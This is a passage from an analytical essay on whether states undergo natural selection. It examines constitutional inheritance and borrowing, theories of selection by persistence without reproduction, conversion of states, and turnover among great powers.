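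Britain, France and the Soviet Union account for well over half of the new states since 1945, so the slope depends largely on three parents and means little, however many offspring they have. Comparing siblings is more informative. This means testing whether two former French colonies are more alike than a former French colony and a former British one, such as the neighbours Togo and Ghana. The new states should also be about the same age, because otherwise the fashions at the time of their independence will look like inheritance.

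### What former colonies kept

New states resemble their former rulers most clearly in their legal systems. Most former British colonies use common law, in which judges' earlier rulings bind later courts, whereas most former French, Spanish and Portuguese colonies rely on written codes. These traditions can outlast a change of ruler. Britain took Seychelles from France during the Napoleonic Wars and governed it until independence in 1976, more than 160 years later, yet the country's civil law still derives from the French code.

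Rutherford, Lupu and colleagues (2016) made something close to a sibling comparison of the constitutions of 194 countries in *Inferring Mechanisms for Global Constitutional Progress*. They scored the similarity of two texts by dividing the number of distinct words that appear in both by the number that appear in either. They then linked each constitution to its closest matches and used a program to sort the network into groups.

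The countries fell into four groups. One consists largely of France and its former colonies, another of Britain and its former colonies, and a third of Spain and Portugal with most of theirs. The fourth combines most of the former Soviet Union with Scandinavian and Persian Gulf countries. By the measure Rutherford and colleagues used, the empire that had ruled a country predicts its group with 65% accuracy, compared with about 28% from group sizes alone. A standard classification of legal traditions reaches 58%, and combining legal tradition with former empire reaches 76%.

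Some of this resemblance may come from language. The texts were all in English, and translators from French probably tend to choose the same English words regardless of the law's content.

The substance of the constitutions followed the empires much less closely. Legal experts had recorded which provisions each one contains, such as a right to strike or a national anthem. For every country, Rutherford and colleagues ranked the other 193 by similarity of wording and again by similarity of provisions. The correlation between the two rankings averaged only 0.23, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Four summary scores of a constitution's provisions still predict its group with 75% accuracy. A former colony's constitution therefore has much the same general style as others in its group, but can differ from them a good deal in detail.

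The date of drafting explains part of the difference. Newly independent countries tended to include provisions that their former rulers' constitutions lacked, and countries were nearly three times as likely to adopt a provision in a first constitution as to add it later by amendment. Whether a constitution included a duty to protect the environment depended mainly on when it was written, and countries that wrote constitutions in the same year tended to include such duties together. References to God depended somewhat more on which empire had ruled the country. Constitutions worldwide have also become more alike over time, which makes a new state's constitution more similar to its former ruler's.

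### Nine parents each

A drafting committee can borrow from any constitution in the world. Rockmore, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *The Cultural Evolution of National Constitutions*, tried to trace this borrowing through 591 constitutions from 1789 to 2008. They cut the texts into blocks of about 500 words and used a computer to find 100 "topics", sets of words that tend to occur together. If a topic was prominent in two constitutions, they counted the earlier as a possible source for the later. They then used an algorithm to search for the network of links that best explained the order in which the topics appeared.

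Constitutions in this network had an average of 8.8 parents. If a new constitution takes each of its features from one of nine unrelated models, chosen at random, the slope for any one model is a ninth, or 0.11. By comparison, if genes alone determined a trait, a child's slope for each parent would be a half. Provisions can still evolve when constitutions have many parents, because each provision can pass intact from one text to another. But having many parents weakens the link between a new state and the particular state it came from, and selection among states requires that link.

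Some of the parents the network assigns are doubtful. It gives Switzerland's constitution of 1848 two parents, Liberia's of 1847 and El Salvador's of 1843. Rockmore and colleagues attribute these links to little more than timing. Canada's constitution of 1791, which the British parliament enacted, has the United States constitution of 1789 as its only parent, but the collection contained almost no other candidates. The links show that two texts share themes and which came first, but not that the later drafters had read the earlier text.

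Most constitutions had fewer than ten offspring, while Paraguay's of 1813 had 70 over about two centuries. This difference is not clear evidence of selection, because Paraguay's most prominent topic consisted of generic legal terms, and being early gave it an advantage unrelated to its merits. The distribution fits a process in which constitutions with many descendants tend to gain more, as in the earlier urn example, where chance alone could produce a large majority of one colour.

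### Constitutions die much younger than states

Constitutions seldom last long. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789, excluding the United Kingdom. 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force. They estimated that more than half of all constitutions last less than twenty years. If states faced the same risk of permanent conquest as they did between 1816 and 2000, a state would on average go through about fifty constitutions before it was conquered.

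*Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (Jones 2025) reports that constitutions have lasted an average of 43 years in Western Europe and North America but only 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Constitutions in these regions have also tended to last longer since 1945. Spain's eleven constitutions before then lasted about 12 years each, and its two since have averaged 29.

Replacing a constitution usually changes much more than amending it. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.98 between a constitution before and after a year of amendments, but only 0.53 between a constitution and its replacement. If each replacement reduced the correlation by the same factor, the correlation with the original would be 0.15 after three replacements, which would typically take less than sixty years. Some of that remaining similarity would exist between any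 two constitutions, since nearly all provide for courts and a legislature.

States themselves do not necessarily change as fast as their constitutions. After Chile returned to democracy, it kept the constitution of its dictator Augusto Pinochet, with heavy amendments, and Colombia went through several changes of regime under one constitution. Elkins and colleagues found that only about half of all new constitutions came into force within three years of a change of regime. A state's police and tax offices may pass from one generation to the next more faithfully than its constitution does, but nobody has compared them across hundreds of countries in the same way.

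### Babies and students

Rendall distinguishes between "having babies" and "having students", and most new states are both babies and students. Micronesia, which the United States administered until 1986, is America's baby in the sense that it emerged from American rule, and the drafters of its constitution also studied the American one closely. More often, a new state's parent and teacher are different states. Once a former colony becomes independent, its government can learn from any state, including those that had no part in its creation.

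Rendall thinks states that copy others matter more in international politics than states that grow out of others, because great powers' offshoots hardly ever become great powers themselves. The only clear exception is the United States, which grew out of Britain's colonies. His example of a state that copied is Germany. Nationalism helped Napoleon's France conquer half of Europe, and Germans adopted it in response. The trait spread even though a united Germany later overtook France, which had made it famous.

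Rendall defines fitness in international relations as expected influence, which includes the chance that others will imitate a state. This definition suits his aim of explaining which traits shape world politics. But under it, a state can become fitter without surviving longer or giving rise to new states, so evidence of high fitness in this sense is not evidence that states reproduce.

### One template for every state

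In *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997), the sociologist John Meyer and three colleagues gave a different explanation for why states are so alike. They argued that governments conform to a worldwide idea of what a proper state looks like, which international organisations and professional experts spread. They imagined explorers discovering an unknown society on an island. They suggested that it would soon have a government with the usual ministries and agencies, be recognised by other states and join the United Nations, whatever the islanders had been like before and whether or not an enemy threatened them.

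Writing a constitution has become part of founding a state. Elkins and colleagues found that most states founded after 1789 wrote one within a year, whereas states that already existed then waited 85 years on average.

St Kitts and Nevis in the Caribbean, Seychelles in the Indian Ocean and Nauru in the Pacific come close to being real versions of the island. Nauru has about 12,000 people on 21 square kilometres, but it has a president, a cabinet, a parliament, a supreme court and a seat at the United Nations. Very small states have multiplied, even though they have to spread the cost of a full set of institutions over so few people. If competition made states alike by removing the inefficient ones, these states should have struggled most. It seems more likely that they adopted the standard institutions because states are expected to have them than because states without them died out.

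Governments may copy institutions because looking like a state is profitable, rather than because the institutions seem proper. Nauru, for example, has switched its diplomatic recognition between China and Taiwan three times, with aid at stake, and it could not have done so without being a recognised state itself. It is hard to tell which motive led a government to copy an institution, but this makes little difference to a theory of selection among states, because in either case governments copied what they saw elsewhere and no state had to disappear.

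The three countries also show how both a parent and a template can influence a new state. Rutherford and colleagues group all three constitutions with those of Britain and its former colonies, so the wording is some evidence of where these states came from. Having a parliament and a supreme court is almost no evidence of origin, since nearly every state has them.

A shared template also weakens selection by reducing variation among states. For a yes-or-no trait, the selection term of the Price equation is p(1 − p) multiplied by the difference in relative fitness, where p is the share of states that have the trait. p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half of all states have the trait but 0.0475 when 95% do, so the same advantage then changes the population only about a fifth as fast. When every state has the trait, the term is zero and selection on it stops.

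States with similar constitutions still differ in what they do. *World Society and the Nation-state* treats "decoupling", the gap between official structures and actual practice, as a normal property of modern states. North Korea's constitution, for example, promises freedom of speech, but the government punishes dissent. Selection could act on differences in practice even if all constitutions were identical, as long as new states inherited those practices. Some probably do, because a new state often starts with the old state's judges, army officers and habits of bribery. Comparing constitutions can't show how much of this lasts.

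### Institutions as the things that evolve

A defender of evolution could apply the theory to states' institutions instead of to states themselves. Lewis and Steinmo argue in *How Institutions Evolve* (2012) that institutions literally evolve. They describe institutions as rules that people pass on imperfectly from one generation to the next and also copy from one another. New ideas supply the variation. Governments choose among them, and a reform then succeeds or fails depending on how well it works with the institutions already in place.

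Treating institutions, rather than states, as the population avoids several difficulties. An institution can have many more copies than there are states, and it can spread or vanish while every state survives. Copying between states also counts as reproduction, since a central bank that one country models on another's is a new member of the population.

In explaining gradual political change, Lewis and Steinmo write that "political systems rarely evolve as a whole", since each is a bundle of rules that people adopted at different times for different purposes. They were not asking whether states undergo selection, but this implies a large concession on that question. If they are right, a state is less like an organism than like a habitat for institutions, and we can infer little about any one institution from the state's survival. The fact that tax systems or courts evolve therefore does not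 support the claim that competition between states selects the well-organised ones.

Their version of selection also differs from the one realists need, because much of it consists of officials deliberately choosing among proposals. Lewis and Steinmo reply that nobody can fully predict how a reform will turn out, so its fitness emerges only after a government has tried it. That is a fair point, and a government that keeps whatever works may end up with institutions that no one designed. But the result still affects the institution mostly through people's decisions to keep or drop it. Unlike an extinct species, a rejected policy can also be brought back later.

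Copied institutions may also work quite differently from the originals. Several African countries adopted Britain's parliamentary system at independence, and Lewis and Steinmo note that such efforts often produced very different politics because the same formal rules operated alongside different local institutions. If an institution's success depends on its surroundings, having worked well in one country gives it only a limited advantage in another.

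A feature that helps an institution last may not help the state that has it. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer if they are easy to amend, partly because a leader who can change the rules has less reason to discard them. In 1937 Brazil's president, Getúlio Vargas, abolished a three-year-old constitution that would have barred him from re-election. A constitution that let him stay in office might well have survived without making Brazil any stronger.

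## Sand grains, clonal groves and other things that last without reproducing

A state can outlast its neighbours for centuries without giving rise to another state. The palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen argued in 1989 that natural selection does not need offspring, and gave an example from geology. Granite is mostly feldspar and quartz, with a little mica. As it weathers, the feldspar and mica turn to clay, while the quartz grains barely change and rivers carry them to the sea. This is why most beaches are largely quartz. The average resistance to weathering of the remaining grains keeps rising, even though no grain reproduces.

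Today's states are more like grains of quartz than the clans of New Guinea, because they rarely disappear and most new states did not grow out of a successful older one. If lasting is enough for selection, it may not matter that states rarely produce new ones.

### Populations that can only shrink

Many philosophers accept that something happens to the sand but doubt that it is interesting. Samir Okasha calls this process weak selection, because it cannot produce adaptations. In *From survivors to replicators*, Bourrat (2014) used computer models to test its limits. Each model starts with 5,000 entities, each with a fixed chance of surviving a round, drawn at random between 0 and 0.99.

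The entities in the first model do not reproduce. After ten rounds, a little over 400 would be left on average, and their mean chance of surviving a round would have risen from about 0.50 to 0.91. This selection is strong, but the population keeps shrinking until nothing is left.

The second model adds one entity that can produce others but cannot pass on that ability. Adding it only delays extinction. In the third model, offspring can inherit the ability, though no parent passes it to more than a fifth of its offspring. The population soon recovers its original size, but offspring do not inherit their parents' chance of survival, so the most durable entities level off at about 5% of the population. They take over only in the fourth model, where offspring also inherit durability.

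Bourrat concludes that selection requires neither reproduction nor heredity, but that complex adaptations such as the eye need some form of reproduction in practice. A chance improvement to a grain of sand stays with that grain, and the next improvement would have to happen to the same grain to build on the first. In a later model, reliable reproduction evolved from a very unreliable kind, so Bourrat regards weak selection and the kind that produces complex adaptations as stages of a single process.

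Unlike a grain of sand, a state could accumulate improvements during its lifetime. At the rate of permanent conquest since 1816, a state would last about a thousand years on average, long enough to pass many thousands of laws. But states die too rarely for their deaths to separate good laws from bad, and when one does die, both usually lose their force together. If good reforms are to accumulate, something else has to remove the bad ones.

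### One grove or many trunks

All the trunks of Pando, a quaking aspen in Utah, grow from one root system, though they cover about 40 hectares and look like a forest. Old trunks die, and new ones sprout within 30 or 40 metres of existing ones. The grove has lasted this way for thousands of years.

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard uses aspens to argue that fitness should mean persistence. An aspen that keeps growing can do better than one that scatters seed, but biologists who count only offspring will miss its success. Bouchard (2014) extends the argument to ecosystems in *Ecosystem Evolution is About Variation and Persistence, not Populations and Reproduction*. On his account, an ecosystem changes as some of its parts outlast others, and it need not have offspring.

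A long-lived state fits this description well. Its parts include laws, courts and tax offices, and some last far longer than others. Part of the Statute of Marlborough, which the English parliament passed in 1267, is still in force, while other laws last less than a year. England would count as fit because it has lasted, even if it had never founded a colony.

Papale (2021) objects in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* that the aspen does reproduce, at the scale of its trunks. Each trunk gives rise to others and passes on its distinctive traits, so the grove is a population of reproducing trunks. Without that reproduction, the grove would die out like the entities in Bourrat's first model.

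Biologists disagree about where growth ends and reproduction begins. Every Red Delicious apple tree descends from a single tree in Iowa, as Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* notes, and on some biologists' definitions they are all parts of one individual. Papale's objection extends easily to states. If new laws take their wording from old ones, then laws are the population and the state is only their environment. That matches Lewis and Steinmo's theory of institutions, which does not show that states themselves undergo selection.

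Neto and Doolittle (2022) reply in *A Chemostat Model for Evolution by Persistence* that both descriptions can be right at once. They imagine a one-litre vessel holding a billion bacteria. Fresh liquid flows in, and an equal volume flows out, taking cells with it. If we treat every cell present at some moment as the founder of a family, eventually only one family will be left. We can say that its cells divided faster or that the family lasted longer. The process can also repeat, since every cell in the surviving family can found a new family.

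A family can also last for reasons other than fast division. Its cells might cling to the wall of the vessel, or mutate so often that an occasional useful mutation saves the family. This makes a good case that selection for persistence need not stop after one round. But the new families come from cell division. The equivalent for states would be regions regularly breaking away to found new states, and few regions do this.

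Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) set the same limit in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*. They treat selection for persistence as another way of describing evolution, not as a new process, and say that it can build on its own results only if something keeps supplying new variants. A simulation in *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026) produced new variants by letting patterns form at random from a constant stock of basic parts. When some patterns lasted longer than others, the population shifted toward the long-lived ones. This shows selection without copying, but not that such a system can keep producing new adaptations indefinitely.

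### Memory and regeneration

Charbonneau (2014), in *Populations without Reproduction*, divides reproduction into two processes. Multiplication makes new members, and inheritance makes them resemble earlier ones. Parents normally do both, but Charbonneau argues that evolution needs only the effects on the population. New members must replace lost ones, and the mix of types must retain the changes that selection has made to it. Charbonneau calls the second effect memory.

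In Charbonneau's thought experiment, a researcher makes several types of bacteria that cannot reproduce and exposes them to a poison. The researcher records each type's share of the survivors, makes a new batch in the same proportions, and repeats the procedure. The most resistant type will eventually dominate, even though none of the bacteria had a parent.

Papale builds on this to set conditions for minimal selection, which only changes the mix of types, and paradigm selection, which can build complex adaptations. Minimal selection requires variation that affects fitness and memory, which is a correlation between the earlier and later mix of types. Paradigm selection also requires regeneration, which is the population's capacity to maintain or increase its numbers by any process that makes new members. Neither kind requires that members have identifiable parents.

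The state system has plenty of memory, because most states in any year already existed the year before. It also regenerates, since far more states have formed than died since 1945. Papale's main biological example resembles the way new states acquire constitutions. A holobiont is an animal or plant together with all its microbes. In a model by the biologist Joan Roughgarden, holobionts with more helpful microbes multiply faster, but hosts and microbes then enter separate pools, and each new holobiont draws from both at random. Helpful microbes spread even though no new holobiont has a single parent. Drafters similarly borrow from about nine constitutions when they write a new one.

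But memory preserves the effects of luck and fashion just as well as those of selection. So few states have died that their deaths have hardly changed the pool drafters borrow from. Papale's conditions therefore allow paradigm selection among states, but they are not evidence that much of it has happened.

Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, argue that paradigm selection requires parents. They accept that things that merely last can undergo minimal selection. They limit their argument to biology and leave the question open for culture, so they do not rule out paradigm selection among states, though their objections are still useful here.

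They point out that no batch of bacteria descends from the one before and that Charbonneau's researcher controls the whole process, so the population itself should not be credited with the capacity to evolve. A constitutional committee plays much the same part as the researcher, but the comparison is less damaging for states because the committee's members belong to one of them, so nobody outside the population is needed. The members still choose what to copy, and past survival shapes the new state through their judgement only if they copy a provision because states that had it lasted, rather than because it is fashionable.

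Their objection to holobionts applies to states more directly. A mutation that kills the host need not kill its microbes, which can move to another host. Parts of a state can also survive its death, as Roman law outlived the Roman empire by many centuries. A state's death is therefore weak evidence against its laws, which may continue to spread.

Zhang and Li also think Papale's definition excludes cases it should include. Suppose half of a population is black and half white, and each black member leaves three black offspring while each white member leaves one white. The next generation is 75% black. Memory is weak by Papale's definition because the mix has changed so much, although this is a textbook case of selection. The problem seems to be the definition's wording more than the idea. In the Price equation, the selection term here is 0.25 and the transmission term is zero, so inheritance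 is perfect. A better definition of memory would be the absence of any change in the mix other than what selection causes.

### Keeping the letters that are right

Memory and regeneration still require a population, but the Gaia hypothesis regards the Earth and its life as one self-regulating system. Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould objected that this system cannot have evolved by natural selection, because there is only one Earth and it has no daughter planets. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, accepts this but argues that natural selection is only one form of a more general process, which can work on a single thing.

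Arthur's model is a lock with 23 wheels, each showing a letter from A to Z, and it opens on one phrase. Someone who spins every wheel once a second and starts afresh each time would need about 10²⁵ years to hit on the phrase, because there are 26²³ combinations. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes at worst. The expected number of rounds is:

- b^L if every letter has to come up at once
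- L/p − (L − 1) if the letters have to come right in a fixed order
- about (ln L + 0.58)/p if they can come right in any order

Here b is the number of possible letters, L is the number of wheels, and p is the chance that a given wheel turns to its correct letter in one round, which is 1/26 for the lock. When any order will do, the search takes only about a minute and a half.

Adding more locks barely helps someone who doesn't keep what works. Even two hundred locks spinning at once would need more than 10²² years. A small population is therefore less of a handicap than it seems, if each member keeps what works.

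Arthur gives three conditions for cumulative selection. The features of the thing must vary randomly over time, some combinations of features must last longer than others, and variation must stay below an error threshold. Above that threshold, right letters are lost so often that the search is no better than guessing. If letters can come right in any order, the threshold is

ν = μ / ((b − 1)(L − 1))

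where μ is the chance that a wrong letter changes in a given round and ν is the chance that a right one does. With 23 yes-or-no features instead of letters, right settings must change less than 1/22 as often as wrong ones. With 100 such features the limit is 1/99, so a more complicated arrangement needs better protection for what already works.

Granite does not meet these conditions. Pouring gravel through a series of ever finer meshes gives the same result as using only the finest, because no new stones appear along the way. The loss of hundreds of European states after 1500 was sieving of this kind to the extent that states simply disappeared. But the survivors were also reforming themselves, and Arthur notes that sieving and cumulative selection can happen together.

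Thomas and colleagues would not go as far as Arthur. They compare many configurations that exist side by side, and they exclude unique things such as the biosphere. The disagreement is partly over words, since Arthur is content to let biologists reserve "evolution" for populations. But it matters for states, because the successive legal codes of one country are stages in the history of a single thing.

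### A state that revises its own laws

Arthur's first condition is the hardest to meet, because governments do not usually pass laws at random. Arthur excludes ordinary learning for the same reason, noting that nobody learns French by talking gibberish to French people until they reply. But Arthur includes the training of neural networks, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a large set of numbers in whatever direction reduces its errors on a random sample of data. If these adjustments count even though they are far from blind, then reform by governments with some idea of what will work could count too.

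Foresight and retention can also work together, so retention still matters when reformers think ahead. A government that could rule out all but five letters on each wheel would still need about 380 million years to open the lock if it kept nothing, but less than two minutes if it kept each right letter.

Bad laws do not reliably disappear sooner than good ones. Britain taxed windows from 1696 to 1851, and people bricked up their windows to avoid paying. It introduced an income tax in 1799, abolished it twice, and has kept it only since 1842, although it was more useful than the window tax to a state at war. Laws often survive because a small group benefits from them and defends them, while the burden is spread over everybody else.

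In some areas of law, though, bad rules may well not last as long as good ones. In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest independently argued that wasteful rules cause more lawsuits, because the people they harm have more to gain from challenging them. Judges would then overturn wasteful rules more often than efficient ones, even if they ignored efficiency when deciding cases. This comes close to meeting Arthur's first two conditions, but only where the people harmed by a bad rule can afford to go to court.

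Speed is less of an obstacle in stable countries. Amending a constitution usually changes little of it, so earlier gains can survive. Replacing the whole text, as countries often do, can lose those gains, but even then most ordinary laws usually stay in force. Progress depends on whether legislators change good laws much less often than bad ones, and nobody has measured this across countries.

Even where all three conditions hold, the process favours laws that last, whether or not they help the state last. Arthur's discussion of Daisyworld, an imaginary planet covered in daisies, illustrates this. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet. Without white daisies to cool it, the planet warms past the temperature at which black daisies grow best, and its temperature settles only when the heat limits their spread. A legal system can likewise settle on arrangements that are hard to remove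 but do the country little good.

Arthur's process also requires no rivals. A state alone in the world could improve its laws in this way, mostly through its officials' decisions about what to keep. So the well-adapted institutions of a long-lived state are no evidence that competition with other states produced them.

### Converting existing members

A state can also spread its institutions by remaking another state without destroying it. The closest match in biology is the prion, a misfolded protein that causes normal proteins with the same chemical sequence to take on its shape. Prions multiply this way without making new protein.

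Charbonneau argued that prions multiply without parents, because the cell makes the protein and existing prions contribute no material to it. Zhang and Li answer that this protein becomes a prion when an existing prion converts it, which makes the existing prion its parent. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction, in which the parent passes on its form but no material. Zhang and Li have the stronger argument, since nothing else in the cell accounts for the new prion's particular shape.

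After the Second World War the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on Poland, Hungary, Romania and several other countries. The people and most of the land stayed the same while the form of government changed. This differs from horizontal copying because the model state brought about the change and the converted states had little say. Japan's leaders, by contrast, chose to draw on Prussia's constitution for their own in 1889.

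In the Price equation, conversion counts as selection if we treat it as reproduction and as transmission if we don't. Suppose one of ten states has some institution and forces it on three others, raising the institution's share from 10% to 40%. If each state counts as its own successor, all ten have equal fitness, so the selection term is zero and the whole rise of 30 percentage points is transmission. If the converter counts as the parent, it has four successors (itself and the three converted states), the converted states have none, and the other six have one each. The selection term is then 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and transmission is zero. The second calculation is better when the converter was mainly responsible for the result, as the Soviet Union was in Poland.

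States could therefore undergo selection through conversion without any of them disappearing from the map. But prions spread quickly because each converted protein can convert others. If the original state and every state converted after it each converted one more per decade, there would be 32 after fifty years, but if only the original state did so, there would be six. The countries the Soviet Union converted rarely converted others on their own.

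The communist states of Eastern Europe also needed continued pressure to keep their new form, whereas a prion keeps its shape without help. Communist rule there collapsed in 1989 and 1990, once the Soviet Union would no longer defend it by force. But imposed institutions sometimes last much longer. American officials drafted most of Japan's present constitution in 1946, during the American occupation. Japan has been free to amend it since 1952 but has never done so.

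## The great powers, a population of fewer than ten

Waltz's critics pointed out that states rarely die. He replied in 1986 that large firms in an oligopoly, a market with a few big competitors, rarely go bankrupt either, but "their fortunes nevertheless rise and fall". Great powers also gain and lose rank, and Waltz expected the fittest to reach the top more often and stay there longer. This reply preserves much of the selection argument, because the low death rate of states no longer counts against it.

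Rendall, who quotes the reply, thinks it is good but notes that it changes the theory. Waltz had derived his predictions from what helps states survive, and states as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea manage to. Staying a great power is much harder, and what helps a state keep that status may not make it safe.

### Fitness as influence

This is why Rendall defines fitness as expected influence. He prefers influence to power because a state may leave its power unused, as the United States did between the world wars, or may change other countries in ways it never intended. He also does not measure how common a trait is by counting those that have it, as a biologist would, because Walmart shapes the market even though there are far more corner shops.

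On this definition, aggression can be fit even when it is dangerous. Sweden stopped competing with the great powers in the eighteenth century and has had three fairly quiet centuries since. Prussia kept competing and came to lead a united Germany, which fought twice for mastery of Europe before the victors partitioned it. Prussia is the better model for a government that wants influence, but not for one that wants security. Helmuth von Moltke the younger, chief of the German general staff, plainly did not put security first when he complained during a 1911 dispute over Morocco that a Germany that backed down would "make money without interference and develop into ninnies".

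Coal and steel add to a country's influence, and so do institutions that turn them into armies. But Rendall thinks a country's beliefs best explain why it takes large risks. The people who hold these beliefs need not be seeking influence. They may think they are serving God or defending freedom. States with such beliefs are more likely to become great powers, so we should expect many great powers to have them.

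This explains behaviour that puzzles realists who assume that states seek security. Rendall doubts that NATO or the European Union endangered the survival of Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal, but they did threaten its influence. He claims only to explain why great powers are prone to actions like the invasion of Ukraine, not why that particular invasion happened.

### Nine great powers in two centuries

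The standard list of great powers comes from the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025), which begins in 1816:

| State | Years as a great power |
|---|---|
| Britain | 1816 to now |
| France | 1816–1940, 1945 to now |
| Russia, including the Soviet Union | 1816–1917, 1922 to now |
| Prussia, later Germany | 1816–1918, 1925–1945, 1991 to now |
| Austria, later Austria-Hungary | 1816–1918 |
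| Italy | 1860–1943 |
| Japan | 1895–1945, 1991 to now |
| United States | 1898 to now |
| China | 1950 to now |

Between four and eight states have held great-power rank at any one time, about six on average. States have lost it seven times, or 5.7 times per 1,000 years that a state has spent as a great power. That is nearly six times the rate at which conquest has permanently removed states since 1816, and not far below the median death rate of New Guinean clans. Waltz's reply therefore does point to a group with more turnover. However, five of the seven losses were temporary. Counting only Austria-Hungary and Italy, which never regained the rank, the rate falls to 1.6. Because all seven losses came between 1917 and 1945, during or at the end of a world war, they are also more like two tests than seven.

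Jack Levy's list of great powers, which Joshua Goldstein reprints, goes back to 1495. On that list the Ottoman Empire lost its rank in 1699, the Netherlands in 1713, Sweden in 1721 and Spain in 1808, and none of them ceased to exist as a result.

Scholars largely agree about which states count as great powers. Huth, Bennett and Gelpi (2006), in *Initiation of Militarized Disputes Among Great Power Rivals, 1816-1975*, name the same nine. *Conceptual and Operational Rules for Major Powers*, an appendix by the political scientist Vesna Danilovic, compares four lists and finds mostly small differences, such as whether China joined in 1945, 1949 or 1950. The main exception is Waltz, who counted only the United States and the Soviet Union as great powers during the Cold War, so for that period his theory applies to a population of two.

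### Whether the argument is circular

Fitness can't explain a state's success if we call the state fit because it succeeded. Rendall replies that fitness means expected success, so a state that gains influence through luck is no fitter than before, just as a slow gazelle is no fitter because a lion happened to catch a faster one.

This answers the logical objection, but a practical one remains. Biologists can tell that speed helps gazelles because they can observe many gazelles, but there are too few great powers to tell in the same way which traits help them. In early 1762 Prussia was close to defeat in the Seven Years' War when the Russian empress Elizabeth died. Her successor, Peter III, admired the Prussian king and made peace. If Elizabeth had lived a few years longer, Prussia might well have ended up as a minor state, and historians might now cite it as proof that aggression fails.

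Sweden is an awkward example for the same reason. It had been one of the most aggressive states in Europe, and it lost its rank as a great power after Charles XII invaded Russia and lost most of his army at Poltava in 1709. It adopted its cautious foreign policy only afterwards. So the contrast is partly between two expansionist states, one of which lost the decisive war.

The definition of a great power is also circular. Danilovic observes that scholars often require a great power to be capable of fighting a major war, but they call a war major because great powers fight in it. Others infer the rank from behaviour, on the principle that "to be a great power is to act like a great power". The dates in the table reflect this. Japan joined the list in the year it defeated China, and the United States in the year it took the Philippines from Spain, although the American economy was already the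 largest in the world. If states get onto the list by expanding, it is unsurprising that the states on it are expansionist. Germany and Japan are better evidence, and they count against Rendall, since both regained the rank in 1991 without conquering anyone. He does accept that states can gain influence in other ways, and gives today's Germany as an example.

Even with a perfect list, a trait can be common among the most influential states without raising a state's expected influence. Suppose a hundred states each start with 10 units of influence. Fifty play safe and keep their 10. The other fifty gamble, with a one-in-five chance of rising to 40 and a four-in-five chance of falling to 2. About ten gamblers will reach 40, so the ten most influential states will all be gamblers. But the average gambler ends up with 9.6 units, slightly less than the 10 held by a state that played safe, so the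 gamblers are less fit by Rendall's definition.

Rendall compares great powers to the players at the top tables of a casino in Monte Carlo, where nobody gets a seat without staking a lot. The analogy may be right about great powers, but casino gamblers lose on average, so it supports the claim that great powers are reckless much better than the claim that recklessness increases expected influence.

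### Whether anyone inherits the winning trait

Rendall accepts that selection requires reasonably stable traits. He suggests that a state's strategic culture (its settled beliefs about international relations) can serve the same function as genes, together with the institutions that preserve those beliefs and choose new leaders who share them.

Russia is a good case for selection acting on a state's beliefs, since its imperial ideology has outlasted both the tsars and the Communist Party. Japan's beliefs have been much less stable. It avoided most foreign contact until the 1850s, was building an overseas empire by 1895, and renounced war in its constitution after 1945. It reversed course twice in less than a century, while a great power has lost its rank only about once in 177 years on average. Selection among great powers therefore has very little time to act on beliefs that change this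 fast.

A trait that lasts mostly does so in the state that already had it. Austria-Hungary's place among the great powers did not pass to a copy of Britain or France. The four newcomers since 1816, Italy, Japan, the United States and China, rose from among lesser states and brought their own institutions. Only the United States was clearly the "baby" of an earlier great power. Japan was more of a "student", but its government chose its teachers. It modeled its navy on Britain's and eventually its army on Prussia's.

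Great-power rank therefore works much like the top division of a football league. Promotion and relegation explain why the clubs in that division are rich, but they don't make football clubs in general any richer. Selection of this kind can explain why the most powerful states behave as they do, which is Rendall's main purpose. But it is not enough to support the older claim that competition produces increasingly well-organised states, because nothing passes the traits of successful great powers to the states that next join them.

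Some selection reappears if we measure influence instead of counting states. Suppose expansionist states' share of all great-power influence rises from 40% to 60% over half a century. In the Price equation, that is a selection term of 0.2, even if no state has joined or left the great powers. But this is minimal selection, since it only enlarges the share of a type that already existed.

### Selection of leaders by voters

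Rendall adds a second process inside each state, where politicians compete for office. What helps a leader stay in power may not help the state gain influence. After the Napoleonic Wars, European rulers knew that nationalism could raise huge armies but also threatened their dynasties, so they sidelined the politicians who appealed to it. By the late nineteenth century, governments had learned to use nationalism. Nationalist politicians then did well at home and also made the state more formidable abroad. Rendall connects this alignment with the two world wars.

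He thinks democracy has since made the two diverge again. Most people care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more, and in a democracy the people who bear the burden of a war can vote against those who start it. Elections therefore favour leaders who seek security, and a democratic great power will pass up some wars that would have increased its influence.

Authoritarian rivals have not overtaken such states, and Rendall explains why by comparing democracies with firms that their workers own and run. These firms take fewer risks, because the workers could lose their jobs as well as their savings, but they do not seem to fail more often than ordinary firms. They are less common because people start fewer of them. Workers who share the profits have more reason to work hard and to see that their colleagues do too, which makes up for the firm's caution. Similarly, the Soviet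 Union put more effort into competing during the Cold War, but the Western democracies had much larger economies.

This part of the theory is plausible because pressures on leaders have many more chances to act than pressures on states. If a country changes its leader every five years, a great power will have about 35 leaders, on average, before it loses its rank.

It is less clear whether the result counts as natural selection. A new president is not the offspring of the last, and resembles him mainly because much the same electorate chose both. If voters pick cautious leaders because they want peace, then deliberate choice explains the caution. The theory is also hard to refute. Competition among states pushes towards expansion and elections push towards security, so either outcome fits the theory. Rendall himself thinks the United States, a democracy for the whole period, has been more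 expansionist than its safety required. He predicts that authoritarian great powers will be more reckless than democratic ones, but there are only a few states on which to test this.

### What luck does in a population of five

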